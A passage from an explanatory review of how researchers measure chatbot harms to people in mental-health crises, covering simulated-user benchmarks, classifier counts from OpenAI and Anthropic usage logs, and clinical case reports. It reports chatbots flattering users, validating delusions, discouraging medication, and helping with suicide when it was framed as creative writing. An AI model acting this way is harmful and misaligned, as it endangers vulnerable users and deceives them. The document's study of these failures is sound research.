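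Conversation history may also affect some chatbots more than others. In a study that Moore and colleagues summarise, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) gave models the history of one simulated conversation and hand-coded 200 results. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits that study with showing that models respond differently to accumulated context, but objects that it covered only five models and left out delusions about AI itself. One conversation is also weak evidence for ranking models, since the ranking might change with a different delusion.

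Concern scores may rise as a conversation gets longer even if the user and the chatbot aren't reinforcing each other's behavior. A SIM-VAIL reviewer raised this objection, and the published paper includes an experiment that addresses it. The team took about 500 conversations, found the first chatbot reply in each that scored 7 or more for concern, and replayed the conversation from there. When they replaced that reply with a calmer one, later replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern over the next five exchanges. One reply can therefore affect later ones, but the chatbot had the calmer reply in its context, so it may have continued in the same tone whatever the user did. The team scored only the chatbot's replies, so the experiment didn't test whether the user contributed to the change.

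*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated people for much longer. The researchers built personas from the chat histories of 22 donors, with a median of 364 sessions each. A small model played each persona for 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory, and a scripted crisis was inserted halfway through. In some versions, the simulated person later came back to the crisis and might be ready for a next step or stuck.

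After a crisis, the assistant's advice was less suited to the person's readiness than in matched stretches without a crisis, mostly because it recommended next steps too early. This happened most when recovery had stalled. Plainly bad advice was rare, but the assistant often left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected. These findings are probably the best support for Morrin and colleagues, because suggesting a therapist is sensible advice on its own, and only the history shows that it came too soon. The study tested one assistant, Gemma 4-31B, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

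### Other ways to build the user

These tests differ most in where the user's words come from. Scripted messages give every chatbot the same test, but the user can't respond to what the chatbot writes. In the MIT simulations, for example, the person gets worse as scripted, however good the replies are. Having a model play the user and adapt to the replies is more lifelike, but each chatbot then has a different conversation, and some conversations may be easier than others.

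VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptive simulated user and has so far focused on suicide risk. One model plays people at set levels of risk, and another scores the chatbot against a rubric based on best practice for managing that risk. MindEval, from the health company Sword Health, uses a model to play a therapy patient and tests whether the chatbot's care is effective as well as safe.

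Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a much larger test in August 2026, with over 50,000 conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and it used the data to make its 157 simulated users more realistic.

| Test | The user's side | What it scores | Scoring and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Adaptive model, up to 10 turns | 13 dimensions of mental health risk | Judge model; 27 doctors rated single exchanges |
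| VERA-MH | Adaptive model at set risk levels | Handling of suicide risk | Judge model; clinicians and academics wrote the rubric |
| MindEval | Model playing a therapy patient | Quality of therapy | Judge model; company compared it with human experts |
| psychosis-bench | 12 scripted messages | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, safety interventions | Judge model scores every turn |
| DelusionEval | Real messages from 18 users | 16 behaviours linked to delusions | Judge model; kappa of 0.57 with human labels |
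| MIT simulations | Messages written in advance from 18 real cases | Whether each reply helps or harms | Judge model; one author checked some scenarios |
| CARE (Min and colleagues) | Model built from 22 users' histories, 60 sessions | Timing and completeness of advice | Clinicians helped design it; reviewers checked personas |
| Transluce | 157 model-played users | 14 behaviours in suicidal, psychotic or manic crises | Judge models; over 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours |

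Everything in the table except the last few words depends on a judge model, and the checks on that model vary a lot. The MIT check is the weakest. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages, a smaller GPT-5 model scored the replies, and GPT-5 was rated the safest chatbot. The scoring model was also given a description of how the scenario was supposed to end, which may have affected its scores for earlier replies.

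### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026), published the same month, reported a matching result in enough detail to show what such a failure involves.

One test has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, so no model plays the user. Most conversations have one or three user messages. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 weighted criteria, such as naming the right kind of crisis service, and three judge models vote on whether the final reply meets each criterion. Across 25 models, when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion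 for directing the person to help 35.3% of the time.

The team reviewed 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% encouraged the person to contact someone, such as a crisis line, a professional or a friend. The other 5.5% offered no route to human help. In most cases the guidance was incomplete or too general for the situation, so the result does not mean that a third of people in crisis got no help.

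The checklists greatly improve agreement, but they do so by narrowing the questions. The judge panel agreed with individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, and the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.64. The psychiatrists who scored replies for empathy and boundaries agreed far less. When the clinicians also said whether they would send a reply themselves, they hardly agreed (a kappa of about 0.05). The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't, a small gap for a score meant to reflect good care.

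Rein and colleagues also tried to measure how replies changed from turn to turn, but gave up because agreement between clinicians' labels for individual turns was about 0.03. This is a practical problem for the trajectory approach, because a judge model's scores for each turn can't be checked against clinicians' scores if the clinicians disagree. Clearer definitions might fix the disagreement, as they did for the final reply.

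Longer replies have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, which complicates the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, came first with 88.4% of the weighted criteria, against a median of 71.4%, but its replies had a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh. The adjustment may penalize long replies too much, since a safety plan takes up space, but someone in distress may not read such a long reply.

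Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. A test that rewards refusals would have counted these empty replies as good behaviour. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts in which the user was becoming agitated, but only 0.8% of those in which the user was planning suicide.

### How newer models do

Of these tests, DistressBench covers the most recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. Transluce tested 77 model variants released up to July 2026. DelusionEval includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, while SIM-VAIL includes nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these results covers the stronger models that developers have released since.

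In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they still helped when the user presented the situation as a practical task, such as a piece of creative writing whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

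DelusionEval found more mixed results. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, but most of that drop may not be progress. The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, it scored 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate is still a large improvement on that fairer baseline. Other developers' models improved less evenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, more than the smaller Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.7 claimed or encouraged a personal bond about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

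Most researchers test models through the developer interface, which lacks the memory, filters and hidden instructions of the consumer apps. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers asked the team to emphasise this limitation. Transluce compared the apps with the developer interface and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. It could not compare the older models involved in the reported tragedies, because the apps no longer offer them.

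### What a simulated user cannot show

Tests with simulated users can't measure effects such as lost sleep or reduced contact with family. Morrin and colleagues add that even transcripts from real users don't reliably show a person's mental state, because two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. They want researchers to ask real users, after short conversations, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how much they want to keep chatting. They also want researchers to find out how the users slept afterward.

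It is also unclear how closely simulated patients resemble real ones. SIM-VAIL's doctors judged whether a real person could plausibly send a given message, which is an easier standard than whether someone with mania would write like that for ten turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles don't reflect how culture, language or education shape symptoms. Min and colleagues offer stronger evidence, since reviewers found simulated messages about as faithful to the personas as real ones (87.9% against 88.0%). But the crisis was scripted, so it is unknown whether the donors would talk that way in a real one.

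The hardest problem to detect is a gap in knowledge that the simulated user and the judge share. Both are language models trained on much the same text. If that text contains little about how, say, an elderly man with depression hints at it, the simulated user won't produce the hint and the judge won't notice that it's missing. Using another company's judge doesn't help much. Scores from SIM-VAIL's two judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, correlated at 0.91, far higher than the correlation between the doctors' scores or between the judge's and the doctors'. That could mean that both judges are accurate, or that both have learned the same idea of what a harmful reply looks like.

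## Counting signs of harm in company usage logs

Company logs remove half of that problem, because the users in them are real people writing what they would have written anyway. A language model still does most of the reading, because people can't read enough messages to produce a count that covers all users. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team at OpenAI goes through ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

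Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe such a search in detail. They used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying Claude conversations without showing them to staff. Their search had five steps:

1. Write a taxonomy. The researchers define each sign of harm and its levels of severity, with examples. A chatbot that lets a wrong statistic pass gets a mild rating for distorting reality, and one that agrees the government is plotting against the user gets a severe one.
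2. Screen. A small, cheap model discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
3. Classify. A larger model applies the written definitions to the rest.
4. Summarise. The model describes each flagged conversation, a program groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without long quotations. The researchers read these summaries.
5. Count. They divide the number of flagged conversations by the total.

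OpenAI's half of Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a simpler method. Programs called classifiers labeled messages or conversations automatically, and the researchers kept only the labels. Both approaches protect users' privacy but prevent the researchers from reading a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right.

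### Users, conversations and messages

The best-known count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

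The two columns differ because most messages from people who show these signs are about something else. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and one of them sends ten that suggest mania. That is 0.1% of users but only 0.01% of messages. In the suicide row, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

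ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* adds the three shares to get nearly three million people. OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the number of separate people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under three million, depending on the overlap.

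OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% of users showing signs of psychosis or mania could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to 3.6%, or 52 times as many, if they are different people every week and the user base stays the same. OpenAI doesn't report how many people recur, so its figure can't be compared with a yearly rate from a health survey.

Counting users can also exaggerate the effect of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and one flagged message is enough to flag the user. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of nearly 10%. Heavy users would look more troubled because they write more. OpenAI doesn't explain how it converts flagged messages into a count of users.

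Phang and colleagues describe the same bias for long conversations and offer a correction. They ask how likely a random sample of K messages from the conversation would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If K is 10, a 100-message conversation with one flag scores 0.1 instead of 1. When the team applied this method to data from their randomised trial, the pattern stayed much the same, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's.

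### How many flags are false

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false flags in order to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates. Some assumed ones show how much depends on them. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier finds 90% of them:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision | Share of users flagged |
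|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |

Even at a specificity of 99.9%, most flags would be wrong, as with the coeliac test. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this. The flagged share consists of real cases that the classifier found plus non-cases that it wrongly flagged, and rearranging that sum gives:

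true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the middle row, this is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which gives back the 0.07%.

This correction can change OpenAI's figure greatly. If its 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, and sensitivity is still 90%, then at a specificity of 99.99% the true share is 0.067%, or about 530,000 people a week. At 99.95% it is 0.022%, or about 180,000. At 99.93% it is zero, because false flags would account for the whole figure. The true share could also be higher than 0.07%. It would be 0.12% if the classifier found only half of real cases and had a specificity of 99.99%.

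OpenAI publishes neither input and doesn't state whether it has already made a correction. Outsiders can't calculate the inputs without access to the logs. The company could measure precision fairly easily by having clinicians read a few hundred flagged cases. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because, in the example above, reading the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would turn up, on average, fewer than one missed case.

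Even a perfect correction would give only the share of users whose messages show signs of illness to a careful reader, so it would miss someone with psychosis who asks ChatGPT only for recipes.

### OpenAI's scores for its own replies

The October disclosure also covers how ChatGPT responded. OpenAI had updated its default model, GPT-5, and reported three kinds of improvement:

| Topic | Test score, August version to October version | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
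|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 80% |

The test scores come from sets of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, so a score of 27% doesn't mean that 73% of ordinary replies were bad. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models graded the replies, and the main measure was whether a reply contained anything OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI used its written taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the large jumps in score could partly reflect the model learning the grading criteria.

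The clinicians' comparison is a useful check on this, and it also showed an improvement, although a smaller one for psychosis than the jump in test scores might suggest. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI gives only relative changes for the clinicians' ratings, so "39% fewer" could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 80% to 49%.

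The clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair. The published figures don't show how far this exceeds chance, which depends on how often each clinician judged replies undesirable. If each had judged half the replies undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be a respectable 0.42 to 0.54. If each had judged a fifth undesirable, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be a poor 0.09 to 0.28.

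OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates of the share of users in distress. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and mentions new tests with simulated conversations, but includes no prevalence figures.

OpenAI still publishes test scores in the "system cards" that accompany its models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 release, reports tests with simulated users who adapt to the chatbot's replies. The score is now the percentage of the chatbot's messages that don't violate policy. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Its scores for mental health (98.1%) and emotional reliance (96.1%) were also slightly lower, but OpenAI treats them as comparable to the previous model's.

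The unit of counting matters here too, because a score of 90% could mean that every ten-reply conversation has one bad reply, or that one conversation in ten has only bad replies. The second would worry me more, since a person in crisis would get no good reply.

 

OpenAI also tried the model on real users and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It says it will investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may be unrealistically hard to handle, or the trial on real users may have included too few dangerous conversations to reveal a difference. OpenAI gives no figures for that trial, so there is no way to tell.

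These scores aren't comparable with those of October 2025, because the conversations, the grading and the measure have all changed. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning a month later and uses a measure called the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. Comparisons within a card are more reliable, because OpenAI reruns some older models on the new tests.

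### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues set out to measure something broader than mental illness. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for each of these:

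- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could distort what the user believes, for example by confirming that the user's family is spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions and actions that depend on their values, such as what to write in a breakup message.

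They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Each rating is none, mild, moderate, or severe.

The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The screening model kept 110,233 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated those. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, and the other two kinds of potential were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

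The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude endorsed or invented something false. Many of those conversations had nothing to do with psychosis. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, as when the chatbot declares that a user's ex is "clearly a narcissist".

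An overall rate also hides large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the share was under 1%. A chatbot that attracted more programmers would look safer by this measure even if it treated lonely users no differently.

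### How well the classifier was checked

Sharma and colleagues publish more about their classifier's accuracy than OpenAI does. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass on everything except "severe". The headline rates count only severe cases, so confusing moderate with severe would change them.

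Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure specificity precisely enough. Even if the classifier had flagged none of 50 harmless conversations, its true rate of false flags could be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false flags. The test set also came from conversations that users had submitted as feedback, with severe cases added, so it doesn't resemble ordinary use.

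The low overall rates are some evidence about a classifier's accuracy. If it flags 0.076% of conversations, it can't be wrongly flagging more than that, so its specificity must be above 99.9%. But this doesn't establish its precision, because in principle every one of those flags could be false.

Some flags were wrong. The scale for treating Claude as an authority was meant to flag users who submit to it, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". These role reversals were the second most common type of case in the flagged group that the team analysed. The screening model also missed cases. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for any kind of distortion potential.

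The ratings for amplifying factors, such as vulnerability and dependence, need similar caution. Distortion potential was generally more common where these ratings were higher, which makes sense, but the same model rated both from the same transcript. If an upsetting conversation led it to raise all its ratings, that would explain some of the link.

### From potential harm to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users immediately regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret and still believed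 the theory.

These figures are better treated as a count of conversations worth investigating than as a minimum number of people harmed. The team considers the rates a likely lower bound because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it. But false flags raise the rates, and the team had tuned these classifiers on only a handful of real examples. A single conversation also can't show whether the user already held the belief, or what happened to them later.

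### Why the rate rose, and why users approved

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled over 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

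The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but they were probably not the only cause, because the rise took several months and a change caused only by the models should have appeared at once. A shift towards riskier topics explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

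Better models could also raise the rate without any increase in the number of conversations with distortion potential. If 600 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about broken code and 20 have distortion potential, the rate is 2%. If the next model writes better code and those complaints fall to 200, the same 20 conversations are 3.3% of the new total of 600. The team can't separate these explanations, but a sample of unrated conversations from each month would have helped to rule out this last one.

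Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential than to conversations in general. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They gave a thumbs up much less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. A company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find harm would therefore find text messages that users regretted sending but miss false beliefs that they still held.

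The comparison has limits, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, developers use ratings like these in training, so the team tested whether training would reward the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, to choose the best answers. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so the preference model didn't filter them out, though it favoured them less than users' own ratings would suggest.

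### A small group of heavy users

These counts don't measure how harm is spread across people. If 1% of conversations are emotionally intense, that could be one in a hundred of every user's conversations, or half the conversations of 2% of users and none of anyone else's. Phang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they linked conversations to user accounts.

A platform analysis from late 2024 covered over three million ChatGPT conversations. Researchers compared a random group of people who used its voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one flagged a conversation, some of 20 narrower classifiers then checked for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a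 pet name.

Among about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote in English, the typical person triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would have hidden these people almost entirely.

The team also surveyed 4,076 users through a pop-up. Power users were slightly more likely than the random group to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey may have missed some of the heaviest voice users, because answering was voluntary and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode had launched on phones.

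The survey is mainly useful as a check on the classifiers. About 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, showed more affection and sought more support. This evidence is modest, but it comes from users' own answers rather than another language model's output. The team had otherwise tested the classifiers only on a small internal set of examples, and it published no error rates.

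Voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did, probably because people who want emotional conversations choose voice. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in their accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. With only the logs, readers could easily have mistaken voice mode for the cause.

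Most of the power users, followed for up to three months, showed little change or a decline in emotional signs, while a small group showed a steady increase. Some of the decline may have been a return to normal, because people entered the study on an unusually heavy day. Phang and colleagues knew too little about the lives of the few who increased to tell whether ChatGPT was causing the increase or something else had gone wrong.

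## Reports and chat logs from people who say they were harmed

A psychiatrist can ask a patient on the ward what they had taken, how they had slept, and whether anyone in their family had been ill, which Phang and colleagues could not do. Case reports therefore give detailed information, but about very few people. A single case can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for, show the order in which events happened, and suggest how one led to another. It can't show how common the harm is, and it can rarely prove the cause, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the AI system.

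### Clinical case reports

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His medical record alone would have suggested that the drug wasn't working. A peer-support worker learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, taught him how chatbots work and agreed limits on his use with him. His delusions weakened over about three months.

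The case suggests that a chatbot can worsen an illness by interfering with its treatment, but it doesn't show how much Noah contributed. The man might have skipped doses anyway, since many people with psychosis don't believe they are ill. The injections, the teaching and the limits on chatbot use were also introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case with more possible causes. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history arrived at an emergency department after a week of euphoria and racing thoughts, having slept about five hours in six nights. His symptoms had begun after an event where he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Since then he had talked at length with ChatGPT, which wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's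 finally unboxed." The hospital prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice against it.

His doctors diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode because the most likely cause was the drugs he had taken just before the symptoms began. His blood tests were normal, and he was neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal. Schizophrenia fitted poorly because his mood was so elevated and because he later recovered, towards the end without an antipsychotic. Bipolar disorder remained possible, but only another episode without drug use would confirm it.

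His recovery doesn't separate the effects of the drugs from those of the chatbot, because the ward removed both and restored his sleep at the same time. His refusal of olanzapine looks like the clearest effect of the chatbot, but even that is uncertain, because he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted chatbot use.

Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret. If it comes first, it is a rival explanation, but if the chatbot keeps someone awake, it is part of how the chatbot does harm. The order of events sometimes helps:

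- The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother was already short of sleep after a long spell on call when she first opened ChatGPT, according to Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*.
- Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who slept little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI. He also used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had had a drug-induced psychosis before.
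- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who would stay up for five hours at night talking to a chatbot. Her log began three months before she reached hospital with mania. She had probably also caught a virus, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorder.

The girl became depressed about two months later, and her diagnosis was bipolar disorder. A report written as soon as the mania cleared could not have included that depression. Augustin and colleagues point out that most reported cases include neither a structured psychiatric assessment nor long-term follow-up.

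The woman whose brother had died had a second episode, which allows a rough comparison within one person. Three months after the first, she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her prescription stimulant and lost sleep again, this time because of air travel. She had also gone back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate. The delusion returned, largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Both episodes followed sleep loss and stimulant use, but only the first followed strong encouragement, so she could evidently become ill without strong encouragement.

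The chatbot's encouragement may still have mattered the first time, since a delusion that has formed once may return more easily. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot helped the original delusion form and was not just its subject. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist outside the team, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, which is compatible with their conclusion.

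*Playing with the dials of belief* lists features that recur across the early cases: insomnia, isolation, unstable mood, stimulant prescriptions and, in some patients with Parkinson's disease, drugs that act like dopamine. These are worth studying but are not yet established risk factors, because they may simply be common among people who spend their nights online.

### Accounts from users and their families

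Support groups can gather far more cases than a clinic, but in much less detail. The Human Line Project put a form on its website for people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Morrin and colleagues removed duplicates and responses with too little detail from the 237 submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. That left 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners.

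Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts. Fifty of those 102 accounts described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

The figure of 50 in 102 covers only the accounts the project received, and the proportion among all users with delusions could be lower. Suppose 1,000 people develop delusions while using a chatbot, and it validates the beliefs of 200 of them. If one in ten of those 200 fills in the form, and one in 40 of the other 800 does, the project receives 20 accounts of each kind. Validation then appears in half the accounts, although it happened in a fifth of the cases. The true proportion could also be higher than 50 in 102, because the second-hand form didn't ask what the chatbot had replied.

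First-hand and second-hand accounts differ a great deal:

| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% (form didn't ask) |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |

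Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to report it, while their families can see it plainly. The other is that families may write in only about the more severe or conspicuous cases. The nearly equal rates of hospital admission count somewhat against the second, although admission also depends on local services and on whether the person accepts help. Comparing a user's own account with a family member's account of the same user would better distinguish the explanations, but such pairs would be difficult to find because the Human Line Project removed identifying details before it shared the data.

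Some of the differences come from the forms. Users themselves, who had more opportunity to mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, did so in 55% of their accounts, compared with 32% of accounts overall. The lower figure therefore may not mean that the other two thirds had been well. The raters also marked 59% of second-hand accounts as describing a first mental illness, although nobody had asked those families about earlier diagnoses.

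Only 86 accounts included the month and year when the harm began, and these dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to draw on users' earlier conversations. Either change could have caused a rise in harm. Morrin and colleagues mention both, and add that the number of users was growing anyway.

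The form could also have produced the cluster, because it opened in August 2025 and people mostly report recent events. Someone whose crisis had ended in 2023 had less reason to look for a support group, and someone whose delusions began in January 2026 had only weeks to recognise them before the data ended. A steady rate of harm could therefore look like a peak in mid-2025. Comparing chatbots would help, because a change to GPT-4o shouldn't affect people who use Character.AI, but only 15 accounts mention Character.AI, too few to show a trend. Timing is also hard to interpret in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, where 24 of 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, when ChatGPT was also gaining users.

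### Nineteen people's chat logs

Chat logs contain what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time, so they don't depend on memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some donors answered a survey that the team advertised on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few.

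All 19 show signs of delusions because the team excluded logs without them. Two people account for 48% of all the messages, so a rate calculated across all messages is heavily weighted towards those two.

To describe this much text, the researchers drew up 53 candidate labels, or codes, from their own reading of the logs and from psychiatric scales. They then labelled samples by hand, had a language model label the same samples, and revised the definitions where the two sets of labels differed. After three rounds they had 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's. They chose codes that were both potentially harmful and fairly common in these logs, which partly explains why the rates are high. The team warns that the codes describe these 19 people and can't be used to distinguish a delusional conversation from an ordinary one.

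Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted it, using the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about suicide and violence.

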